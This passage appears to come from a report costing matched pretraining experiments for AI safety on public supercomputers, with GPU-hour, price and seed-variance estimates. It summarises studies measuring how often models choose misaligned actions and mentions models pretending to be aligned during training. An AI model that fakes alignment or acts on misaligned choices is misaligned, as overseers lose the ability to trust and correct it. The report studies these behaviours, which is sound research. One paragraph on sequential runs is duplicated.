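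New capacity therefore has to come from other budgets. One candidate is an NSF programme for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which NSF says the operations centre will work with. The hubs would help more universities get some computing time, but they would be small sites, and a large pretraining run needs one big site. The other candidate is Horizon. Dan Stanzione, TACC's director, told Bruch that the facility Horizon belongs to will provide computing that NAIRR users need.

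### Horizon

Horizon, run by TACC for the University of Texas at Austin, is NSF's new flagship supercomputer and the first machine of a facility in which NSF is investing over $400 million. Its schedule slipped during 2026. TACC's *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation’s Leading Scientists* (2025) scheduled full operation for the spring, but a later version of the announcement, *Horizon*, moved the first phase to the autumn. *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported in July that the GPU racks were working. The first early users got access on November 17, according to the *Horizon User Guide* (2026), and the machine was not yet in full production a week later.

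The GPU part has 1,000 nodes, each with four of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100 and GH200. TACC gives the machine's 16-bit speed as 20 exaFLOP/s, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, but doesn't state whether this assumes sparsity. It almost certainly does, since Nvidia advertises the chip at about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity and half that without. The dense peak is then 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU and 10 exaFLOP/s for the machine, nearly the same as Alps.

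Nobody has published a yield for a long language-model run on Horizon, which has only just opened. If its GPUs deliver 20% of their dense 16-bit peak, as those on Alps did, the calculation is:

- training yield: 0.2 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour
- training per day: 4,000 × 24 × 1.8 × 10^18 = 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP
- time for 10^25 FLOP: 58 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 1.6 years. If the advertised speed turned out to exclude sparsity after all, both times would halve.

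The hardware looks suited to large jobs. Each node has two 800-gigabit-per-second network connections, which give each GPU 400 gigabits per second, twice as much as in the GH200 machines. The GPUs are about 2.5 times as fast, so network bandwidth is slightly lower relative to computing speed. However, every GPU node can communicate with every other at full speed, which isn't the case on JUPITER.

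An ordinary user can't use the whole machine, because the largest GPU queue limits each job to 256 nodes, or 1,024 GPUs, for 48 hours. TACC says users can chain jobs for as long as they need, with each job resuming from the previous one's saved state. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 1,024 GPUs would take 226 days, plus any time jobs spent waiting in the queue. TACC can change these limits, but a pretraining project would have to ask.

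An AI safety group would compete for time on Horizon with scientists in other fields. TACC designed the machine with 11 research teams, which simulate galaxies, earthquakes, viruses and new materials. These teams are among its first users, and their software also serves as its acceptance test. One of them, a particle-physics group, expects to need six months on Horizon for a single set of calculations, so physicists are used to asking for machine time on the scale that a pretraining experiment would need.

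### The Energy Department's machines

The Energy Department runs the fastest computers in the United States for its own laboratories and for outside scientists. As with Horizon, the table assumes that training achieves 20% of the dense 16-bit peak. For Aurora, it also gives an estimate at 10%. The times for Equinox and Solstice assume that their Blackwell GPUs match Horizon's.

| Machine | GPUs | Dense 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Status in late November 2026 |
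|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | at least 37,600 | about 14.5 | 40 days | 1.1 years | in service |
| Aurora | about 63,700 | about 53 | 11–22 days | 109–218 days | in service |
| Lux | about 4,030 | about 10 | 58 days | 1.6 years | open since mid-November |
| Tara | 2,688 | 2.7 | 221 days | 6 years | in service |
| Equinox | 10,000 | about 25 | 23 days | 231 days | due in 2026 |
| Solstice | 100,000 | about 250 | 2.3 days | 23 days | planned |

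The NAIRR pool included none of these machines on its September 2025 and January 2026 lists. The Energy Department's main contribution to the pool is a set of experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Michael and Middelkoop mention the department's large computing centres only as places where researchers may apply separately.

### Frontier and Aurora

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Aurora, at Argonne, ranked third and fourth on the November 2026 TOP500 list, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). El Capitan, the American machine ranked above them, mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme, so outside researchers can't count on getting time on it.

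Frontier has more than 9,400 nodes with four AMD MI250X GPUs in each. Software treats each MI250X as two GPUs, so papers sometimes report twice as many GPUs for the same job. The Finnish machine LUMI has nearly 12,000 MI250Xs and a 16-bit peak of 4.6 exaFLOP/s, which works out to 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per MI250X. At that speed Frontier's 16-bit peak is about 14.5 exaFLOP/s, a little above that of Alps and well below JUPITER's 23.3. Frontier still ranks above both on the 64-bit TOP500 benchmark, as the MI250X was designed mainly for 64-bit physics.

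LUMI also gives some indication of how efficiently Frontier would train. Training on one LUMI node took about 2.5 times as long as Raffi and colleagues had estimated. If their estimate assumed peak performance, the node reached about 40% of its peak, close to what Apertus reached on 32 GPUs. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that AMD's chips would lose about as much efficiency as Nvidia's in a large run. The time lost to failures over several months is harder to guess, and 40 days of training could easily become 60 or 80.

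Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six Intel GPUs each. By Intel's specifications, each GPU can do about 0.84 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the whole machine would peak at 53 exaFLOP/s, more than twice JUPITER's peak. At 20% of its peak, Aurora would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under four months, faster than any other public machine now in service. That percentage seems optimistic, since developers write most training software for Nvidia's chips first. Even at 10%, Aurora would be slightly faster than JUPITER at 20%.

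There is direct evidence that researchers can pretrain language models on Aurora, but only on a small part of it. Each node has 12 GPU tiles, two per Intel GPU. Vooturi and colleagues completed pretraining runs on 3,072 tiles, which is 256 nodes, or 2.4% of the machine. Their largest scaling test used 12,288 tiles, which is 1,024 nodes, or just under 10%. A run on half of Aurora would be about five times the size of that test.

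Frontier and Aurora both use HPE's Slingshot network, as Alps does, so the network fixes from the Apertus project may help there. Most of the other Apertus fixes concerned Nvidia's drivers, compilers and memory design, and a team on either machine would have to find the equivalent faults itself. If a group used the existing Apertus model as its control and trained the intervention model on Frontier, the two models would differ in chips and software as well as data. Small differences in rounding are probably no worse than a different random starting point, but a fault in newly adapted software could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

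Outside researchers can get time on these machines through national competitions, as a Tom's Hardware article notes for Argonne's facility. The competitions are open to many fields, and a pretraining project must show that its science justifies the computing time.

### Lux and Tara

Two smaller machines opened in late 2026, and on paper each could host a 10^25 FLOP run. Lux is an AI machine at Oak Ridge with more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X GPUs, eight to a node. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) checks the count by dividing the machine's 64-bit peak by AMD's figure for one chip, which gives about 4,030. Oak Ridge advertises 20 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit numbers. Assuming that this excludes sparsity, Lux's 16-bit peak is 10 exaFLOP/s, almost the same as Horizon's.

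Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year, or 28 million GPU-hours. Half go to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that began in November 2025 and applies AI to scientific discovery. The other half go to AMD, which paid part of the cost, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Each half could deliver about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year at 20% of peak, so Lux has the capacity for frontier-scale pretraining experiments.

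An AI safety group would have difficulty getting access to Lux. One of the first Genesis projects on the machine trains custom models for materials and manufacturing, so model training is an accepted use, but that project serves a scientific goal the Energy Department chose. The other first projects concern fusion plants and river forecasts. A study of how training data affects a chatbot's behaviour would need the department to widen its goals, or AMD to give or sell some of its half of the machine, which TechRadar describes as up for sale.

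Tara, at Argonne, has 672 nodes with four GH200s each, according to *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. This makes it closer to the European machines, so the Alps yield applies to it more directly than to the other American machines in the table. Tara has about half as many GPUs as Isambard-AI and would need 221 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

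ALCF, Argonne's computing facility, intends to use at least some of Tara's time to run trained models for its users. A second new system, Minerva, will also run trained models and is meant for training too. But ALCF's *Supercomputing Resources* lists only eight Minerva nodes with eight Blackwell GPUs each, which would take almost ten years to deliver 10^25 FLOP.

### Equinox and Solstice

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two much larger machines for Argonne, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Equinox would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and arrive in 2026, and Solstice would have 100,000. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes them as machines researchers could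 use to train frontier models for open science. Of all the American plans, this one comes closest to what a large pretraining experiment needs.

Press reports gave the pair a combined speed of 2,200 exaFLOP/s, a figure that HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* cautions readers to interpret carefully. It works out to 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each of the 110,000 GPUs, which matches the speed per GPU that TACC gives for Horizon in 4-bit numbers, a format used mainly for running trained models. The pair's dense 16-bit peak is an eighth of the reported figure, 275 exaFLOP/s, which is still about 12 times JUPITER's.

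At 20% of peak, Equinox would be about as fast as JUPITER, and Solstice could complete 10^26 FLOP in 23 days and 5 × 10^26 in under four months. A project with a tenth of Solstice would have as much computing power as all of Equinox.

Equinox was due in 2026, but as far as public announcements show, it was not yet running in late November. When the machines were announced, it was also unclear whether Oracle or the laboratory would manage them, which could affect who gets to use them.

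Solstice looks further away. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build a supercomputing centre with 100,000 GPUs (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Smith doesn't mention Solstice, but the site, the number of GPUs and the supplier are the same, so this is probably the same project under a new name. Argonne estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment in its first 18 months, and was still looking for partners to provide it.

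Private financing would leave less time for public research, because investors will expect payment or computing capacity in return. But Argonne asked how a consortium of universities and medical centres might give researchers more computing power than their own institutions could buy. It also invited organisations to co-fund the centre or reserve capacity in advance. A funder of AI safety research could have responded by the August 21 deadline. If the project goes ahead, reserving time before construction may be easier than winning it afterwards.

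## What an intervention run and its control arm cost

Two teams have pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test how a change in the data affects behaviour. Each arm took 16,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours. At the yield Alps delivered, a matched pair with 10^25 FLOP in each arm would take about 29 million GPU-hours, or 36 million with supporting work, and renting that much time would cost roughly $100 million. Cheaper designs exist, but each leaves some question unanswered.

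### Pairs that researchers have already run

In the biology-filtering experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list technical terms from papers on dangerous biology, producing a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The stricter filter removed every document containing two or more of them, about 8% of the pretraining text. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored nearly half of them.

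On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, the unfiltered control scored 43% and the filtered models 34% to 37%, where guessing would score 25%. On a harder version without the answer options, the control scored 36% and the filtered models 24% to 27%, which is about chance. The filtered models did as well as the control on general knowledge. They still lacked the weapons-related knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material, though they could use such information when a prompt contained it.

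The team measured 558 × 10^12 FLOP/s per H100 and calculated that one arm takes 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on its 128 GPUs. Its figure of 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP per arm exceeds the rule-of-thumb estimate of 2.3 × 10^22 mostly because the GPUs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass. The rule-of-thumb estimate gives a yield of 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, twice the planning figure for Alps. A job on 128 GPUs loses much less time to communication than one on 4,096, and a yield calculated from speed leaves out downtime.

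Besides the control and the arm without text about AI, Tice and colleagues trained one arm with added synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly and another with added documents about AIs behaving well. The additions made up about 1% of the tokens. Each run used about 20,000 H100-hours. On the main set of test scenarios, the control chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the "bad AI" arm 51% and the "good AI" arm 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the control chose it 34% of the time and the "good AI" arm 9%. The team thanks the Bristol computing centre for access to Isambard, so a public machine has already hosted at least part of such a pretraining experiment.

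*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used smaller models and more arms, with five main arms at each of two model sizes. It mainly compared inserting the same material from the first token with inserting it only near the end.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens per arm | FLOP per arm | GPU-hours per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 15,600 |
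| Text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 20,000 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, larger | 3 billion | 500 billion | 9 × 10^21 | not given |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, smaller | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 1 × 10^21 | not given |

Both 6.9-billion-parameter projects kept their models small on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues stopped scaling once the control could answer half the questions on a standard biology test, and spent the rest of their budget on more filtering experiments. Tice and colleagues say they preferred several weaker models to fewer models capable of advanced misbehaviour. The GPU-hours in one bare pair at 10^25 FLOP would be enough for about 1,400 arms of the size they used, so a large pair is justified only if it can answer a question that 1,400 small runs can't.

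### The cost formula

The size of a pair depends on the run size, on how much of the training the two arms share, and on the work around the runs:

pair FLOP = run size × (2 − shared fraction) × (1 + overhead)

If the intervention and control arms share a fraction s of their training, the team runs that part once and the remaining 1 − s twice. Together the arms use s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s times the compute of a single run, or twice the compute if they are fully separate.

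Overhead covers pilot runs, discarded runs, evaluation, and the same post-training for both arms. It excludes time lost to ordinary restarts because the training yield already accounts for that time.

A detailed budget for a similar experiment gives an idea of how large overhead is. Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining* is a 2026 proposal, posted on a site where donors fund research projects, to apply post-training methods partway through pretraining. For its larger stage, with 3-billion-parameter models, the calculation is:

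- pretraining: 180,000 GPU-hours
- interventions, post-training and evaluation: 14,760 GPU-hours
- contingency of 15% on all of that, for restarts, tuning and failed runs: 29,200 GPU-hours
- overhead: (14,760 + 29,200) ÷ 180,000 = 24%

The smaller stage works out at 26%. An overhead of 25% is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a team that copies a working recipe. A worked example for two separate runs of 10^25 FLOP, at 0.7 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour:

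- bare pair: 10^25 × 2 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP
- GPU-hours: 2 × 10^25 ÷ (0.7 × 10^18) = 28.6 million
- with 25% overhead: 28.6 million × 1.25 = 35.7 million

The uncertainty in the yield matters more than the uncertainty in the overhead. Across the plausible range of yields, 0.5 to 1.0 × 10^18, the same pair takes 25 to 50 million GPU-hours.

The overhead could rise well above 25% if a team develops its own recipe, which takes far more compute for experiments, as it did in the Apertus 1.5 project. Long reinforcement learning could also raise it. Tice and colleagues gave each model about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning and a round of preference training, which is very little compared with 550 billion tokens of pretraining. They left out the long reinforcement learning that companies now use, and some companies may use as much compute for that stage as for pretraining. Including that much in both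 arms could double the compute needed for the pair.

Preparing the data adds little GPU time at this scale. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is nearly a fifth of the GPU-hours for one training arm, although filtering needed less than 1% as many FLOP. Much of the filtering runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have been idle for part of that time. The GPU time needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, not the size of the model. Filtering 15 trillion tokens the same way would take about 79,000 GPU-hours, or half a per cent of the GPU-hours for a 10^25 FLOP training run.

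### Shares of a machine, and money

The table gives the combined compute for the intervention run and its control arm in machine-years, including 25% overhead. One machine-year is every GPU on a machine running for a year, which is 47.7 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, 94.2 million on Alps and 206 million on JUPITER.

| FLOP per arm | GPU-hours for the pair | Isambard-AI | Alps | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
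| 10^25 | 36 million | 0.75 years | 0.38 years | 0.17 years |
| 10^26 | 357 million | 7.5 years | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.8 billion | 37 years | 19 years | 8.7 years |

Without overhead, the intervention run and its control at 10^25 together take 60% of a year on Isambard-AI, 30% on Alps and 14% on JUPITER. Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026), so a single experiment would displace hundreds of projects. On JUPITER, it would be one very large project among many.

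Researchers who win time on a public machine usually don't pay for it, but putting a price on that time shows what the state gives up by granting it. The Manifund proposal budgets $3.00 per hour for an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, though this is one applicant's assumption and not a market average. *Our first investments* (2026), from Sovereign AI, a UK government body that backs AI companies, values "over 3 million" GPU-hours on the national pool at an estimated £14 million. That is at most £4.70 an hour, roughly double the Manifund rate in dollars.

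A third figure is the cost of producing each GPU-hour. Isambard-AI cost £225 million. If it runs for five years with no idle time, it will supply 239 million GPU-hours, at 94 pence each. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) describes a 5-megawatt facility, or about 0.9 kilowatts per GPU. Electricity therefore adds 23 pence per GPU-hour at an assumed price of 25 pence per kilowatt-hour. The total of about £1.20 leaves out staff, repairs and idle time, so the real cost is higher.

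For the 36 million GPU-hours of a pair at 10^25, these rates give:

- $107 million at the Manifund rate
- up to £167 million at the government's valuation
- about £42 million at the bare cost of production

At 10^26, all three figures are ten times larger. An intervention run and its control arm would together use 357 million GPU-hours, one and a half times what Isambard-AI can supply in five years. A funder that wanted to run both at that size would do better to buy a machine.

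Existing experiments have had much smaller budgets. O'Brien and colleagues paid $476,000 for all their pretraining. Geodesic Research, the Cambridge non-profit where several members of Tice's team work, reported in a funding application on Manifund that the UK's AI Security Institute had given it H100 time worth about $500,000. The lowest estimate for a pair at 10^25 is around a hundred times either sum.

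### Branching from one checkpoint

The most direct way to reduce the compute is to train one model part of the way, save a checkpoint, and start both arms from it. If the arms share 90% of the training, the factor in the formula falls from 2 to 1.1, and the pair at 10^25 takes about 20 million GPU-hours with overhead instead of 36 million. Each further arm adds a tenth of a run.

O'Brien and colleagues appear to have saved compute by starting several models from the same checkpoint. They list four checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, each trained on 500 billion tokens, and eight finished base models that differ in their starting checkpoint and in the data used for the last 50 billion tokens. That makes 2.4 trillion tokens of training, compared with 4.4 trillion for eight models trained separately.

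Branching early saves much less. If the intervention run and its control share the first 20% of training, together they take 1.8 times the compute of a single run, a tenth less than two separate runs. The Manifund proposal branches at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through to find out when an intervention works best. Finishing all those branches takes 160,000 of the 180,000 GPU-hours it budgets for pretraining in its larger stage.

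Branching is useless when the change has to act from the first token. A model trained on dangerous biology for 90% of its run can't show how much of that knowledge a model trained without the material would have. Other interventions are harder to judge, since the starting point can change the result. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared safety interventions that began at the start, 20% or 60% of the way through. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models. With a generation method that steers the model towards safe text, starting from the first token worked best. An effect measured from a branch at 60% is therefore weak evidence of the effect from the beginning.

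When an intervention adds material, branching from the control run late in training seems to work quite well. Tice and colleagues made one version of their "good AI" model by starting from a finished control and adding the documents only in the final 1% of training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version that had seen such documents throughout. Largely for this reason, Geodesic Research is moving away from full pretraining runs. It instead adds material late in the training of open base models, mostly an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active.

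This is the best argument against running a large pair. Training both arms on a further 50 billion tokens from that base model would take 2 × 6 × 12 × 10^9 × 50 × 10^9 = 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 10,000 GPU-hours at the Alps yield. That is half the GPU-hours of one 6.9-billion-parameter arm, for a model that Geodesic rates as roughly equal to OpenAI's o4-mini. But this method can only test the effects of adding material late, not of removing it, and the evidence that late additions match early ones comes from one model size and fairly light post-training. The Manifund proposal cites OpenAI research in which the effects of such additions could fade under later post-training. Testing whether the effects of material included from the start last longer would need full runs.

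### Borrowing a control that already exists

If someone has already published the control, a team needs only the intervention run, which halves the compute. Apertus 70B is the largest candidate for such a control. Repeating its recipe with one change would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (0.7 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour) = 9 million GPU-hours, or 11 million with overhead. The run would last less than a quarter of a year on Isambard-AI and cost about $34 million at the Manifund rate.

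The control and the new run would differ in more than the data. The Apertus engineers' repairs to drivers and network software mostly affected speed and stability, but Coles and colleagues also describe a fault in the training code that delayed part of the parameter corrections and made large runs unstable. Fixing it changed the training computation, and a team starting today would use the repaired version throughout.

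Some of the choices made in training Apertus also limit which experiments it can be used for. Its developers filtered toxic text and personal information out of the data, according to *Apertus*, so it can't be the unfiltered arm in a test of removing toxic text. They also used a training objective that strongly suppresses word-for-word recall, so an experiment on whether models memorise dangerous details would start from a model trained to memorise less.

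A team can check for drift by repeating a smaller control. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained on the same data and with the same recipe as the 70-billion-parameter one. Training it again on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a million GPU-hours, which is a ninth of the compute for the main run. If the new copy behaved like the published one, the published 70-billion-parameter model would be a more credible control.

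Tice and colleagues borrowed their control more carefully. They took it from O'Brien's team after 500 billion tokens of training, then trained it through the same final stage as their other arms. Any difference in software could only affect the first 91% of the control's training, and the two projects ran within a year or so of each other.

### A model with fewer active parameters

Training a pair of mixture-of-experts models can take far less compute than a pair of dense ones. Two runs the size of Trinity Large, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP each, would take about 3.8 million GPU-hours, or 4.7 million with overhead, which is a tenth of a year on Isambard-AI. A pair the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take nearly as much compute as a pair at 10^25 FLOP each, but the models would be comparable to the best closed models of mid-2025.

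Training a mixture-of-experts model instead of a dense one saves money and still lets researchers change the data from the first token, so it is more attractive than branching or borrowing for a filtering experiment. The main risk is practical, since nobody has published the yield of a large mixture-of-experts run on a GH200 machine. Researchers also can't know in advance whether a data effect found in one kind of model holds in the other. A result about mixture-of-experts models would be useful anyway, since many recent open-weight models are of this kind.

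### A ladder of smaller pairs

A team can train a series of pairs at increasing sizes, instead of one large pair, to see whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays the same. One pair at each of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP per arm would take 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, or about 4 million GPU-hours with overhead. That is a ninth of the compute needed for the pair at 10^25.

Ladders have produced at least one useful trend. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a follow-up to the biology experiment, in which Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. The filter became more effective as models grew, across two orders of magnitude of scale. This gives a company some reason to expect the filter to work in a larger model too.

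Extrapolating from smaller models is riskier for behaviour than for knowledge. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions because their models couldn't manage long reasoning, tool use or extended tasks. Some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as a model pretending to be aligned while its developers train it, requires those abilities. If even the largest model in a series is too weak to deceive anyone, the series can't show how data affects such deception, however smooth the trend across sizes. This is the strongest reason to run a large intervention and control pair, and the models must be large enough for the behaviour to appear in the control.

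The options compare as follows, with 25% overhead and $3 per GPU-hour throughout.

| Design | GPU-hours | Price | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs at 10^25 | 36 million | $107 million | nothing, apart from replication |
| Two arms sharing the first 90% | 20 million | $59 million | any change that must act early |
| New 70B run with Apertus as control | 11 million | $34 million | certainty that only the data differ |
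| Two runs the size of Trinity Large | 5 million | $14 million | direct evidence about dense models |
| Single pairs at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 | 4 million | $12 million | behaviour that only larger models show |

### How much two identical runs differ

Even two separate runs at 10^25 can't distinguish a small effect from chance. The chance variation comes from the seed, a number that determines the random starting values of the parameters and the order in which the model reads the documents.

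In published experiments, it is already hard to tell whether a gap between models is due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues trained two models with the same pretraining filter, changing only how they filtered the last 9% of the data. The models scored 47% and 54% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The milder filter may have kept more useful text, or the gap may be luck. Tice and colleagues found that their "good AI" model scored 11 points below the control on each of two reasoning tests. They wrote that the cost of pretraining kept them from measuring variation between seeds, which matters for their conclusion that the method reduces capability only slightly.

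If one arm's score has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two independent arms has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and it must exceed about 2.8σ to be significant at the usual 95% level. Nobody has measured σ for these safety scores. If it were 2 points, a difference of 6 points would be significant, and if it were 5 points, the difference would have to be about 14. The drop from 45% to 9% in Tice's experiment would be significant in either case, but the drop from 45% to 31% for filtered data would be borderline if σ were 5 points.

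For ordinary benchmarks, the evidence on how much results vary between seeds is mixed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found highly consistent training, apart from some outlier runs. The largest model had 410 million parameters, a seventeenth of the size used in the safety experiments. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tested a warm-up on artificial languages before real text, trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds per arm. The control's average score varied by half a point across seeds, and the warm-up raised the score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But on one test of grammar, the effect was −0.3 with one seed and +0.9 with another.

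*Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Accuracy varied greatly on most benchmarks, even among runs that read the data in the same order.

These results are fairly consistent if averages over many tests vary much less than scores on single tests. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) supports this. Its researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the score on one of the ten ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The three models shared most of their training, so complete runs should differ more. A safety experiment usually depends on one narrow score, which varies more between runs than an average does.

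Giving both arms the same seed may not help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Almost any small disturbance seems to cause most of the variation, and changing the training data is itself a disturbance. In the warm-up experiment, the gain varied less than the control did, which hints that sharing a seed does help, but three seeds are too few to settle it.

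Small pairs can supply the missing σ with little compute. Ten pairs at 6.9 billion parameters would take 20 runs of about 20,000 GPU-hours each, or 400,000 in total, which is 1.4% of the bare pair at 10^25. Ten pairs are better than five because the estimate of σ could be too small by a factor of nearly three with five pairs, and nearly two with ten. Applying the estimate to larger runs assumes that σ doesn't grow with model size, which the team can test by repeating the ten pairs at the next model size up.

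Researchers could then use the small pairs to predict the effect in the large pair if the trend continues, and to estimate how far a single pair could miss that prediction by chance. A result well outside that range would be evidence that something changes with scale.

Replicating the post-training costs even less. The Manifund proposal runs each post-training recipe with four seeds but each pretraining run with only two, since dropping to one pretraining seed would halve its entire budget. The extra post-training seeds are useful for measuring chance variation in post-training, but they don't measure it in pretraining.

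### Both arms at once, or one after the other

In theory, two arms take the same total time whether they run simultaneously on half the machine each or one after the other on all of it. On Isambard-AI, an intervention run and its control arm alone, at 10^25 FLOP, would take 218 days either way.

In practice, smaller jobs use their GPUs more efficiently because they communicate less and fail less often. At the pessimistic yield of 0.53 × 10^18 for a job on 8,192 GPUs, running the two arms one after the other would take 38 million GPU-hours. Running them at the same time on 4,096 GPUs each would take 29 million.

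Running the two arms in parallel also protects the comparison, because a system upgrade like the one on Alps during the second Apertus project would affect both at the same point in training. If the arms run in sequence, the upgrade may fall between them, which weakens the comparison in the same way as a borrowed control, though less severely.

If the two arms run one after the other, the project holds fewer GPUs at any time, and the team can catch a mistake in the recipe before repeating it in the second run. Catching mistakes early is a considerable advantage because experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error prone and slow to give feedback, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns.

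Running the intervention and control arms one after the other lets a project hold fewer GPUs at any time and catch a mistake in the recipe before repeating it in the second run. Catching mistakes early is a considerable advantage because experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error prone and slow to give feedback, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns.

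A staggered start keeps most of the benefits of running the two arms together and of running them in turn. The intervention arm starts a week or two after the control, on its own block of GPUs, with the same software image and the same number of GPUs. Most faults in the setup should appear in the first arm, while stopping it would still waste little compute. On JUPITER, two arms of 4,096 GPUs each would occupy 35% of the machine for about five months if they overlapped, or 17% for nearly ten months if they ran one after the other.

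## How large public compute allocations are awarded now

One arm of 10^25 FLOP takes about 14 million GPU-hours on GH200 chips at the throughput achieved on Alps, and a matched pair with supporting work takes about 36 million. No published ceiling in the main British, American or EU schemes is high enough for even one arm. The largest British award would cover a tenth of an arm, and the largest American and EU awards would cover between a fifth and three quarters. Switzerland has given language models more GPU-hours than any of these ceilings would allow, by allocating a block of time to a standing national programme.

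### The UK's open calls

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, awards time on Isambard-AI through three routes, described in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The Gateway route gives researchers at any UK organisation up to 10,000 GPU-hours for up to three months. Rapid Access gives small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours, also for up to three months. A project that has used 90% of its award can ask UKRI once for another 50%. These two routes take applications at any time and decide quickly, but their awards are small. One arm of the experiment by Tice and colleagues, which used a model with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so a full Gateway award would cover about half of it.

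Larger projects have to wait for a call called AI Open Access. According to UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), the latest round closed in July, and projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months. The lower limit happens to match a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter runs with 25% overhead. The upper limit and the budget for the whole round convert as follows:

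- largest award: 1.4 million × 0.7 × 10^18 = 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of a 10^25 run
- whole round: 8 million × 0.7 × 10^18 = 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just over half of a 10^25 run

Even if UKRI had given every hour in the round to one team, that team could not have finished one arm. The ceiling has been rising, though. An earlier round, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offered at most 1 million hours over six months, split between Isambard-AI and Dawn, another machine in the national pool.

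Applicants each score up to five of one another's proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline forfeits their own application. UKRI keeps reviewers in separate pools so that nobody can improve their own chances by marking down a rival. It then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority, with a partial lottery if there isn't enough compute time for every proposal in it. A lottery can also decide who gets time in the middle tier. A large pretraining proposal could therefore score well enough to qualify for time but receive none because of the lottery.

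The scoring criteria require applicants to show that they have used GPUs before and that their research now depends on more of them. A team that has already trained a series of smaller pairs could do this easily. Fitting the subject to UKRI's priorities would be harder. The priority areas are engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, and they don't include AI safety. AI for scientific discovery covers new algorithms and software tools, so a safety team could probably fit there, but it would have to argue that its work belongs.

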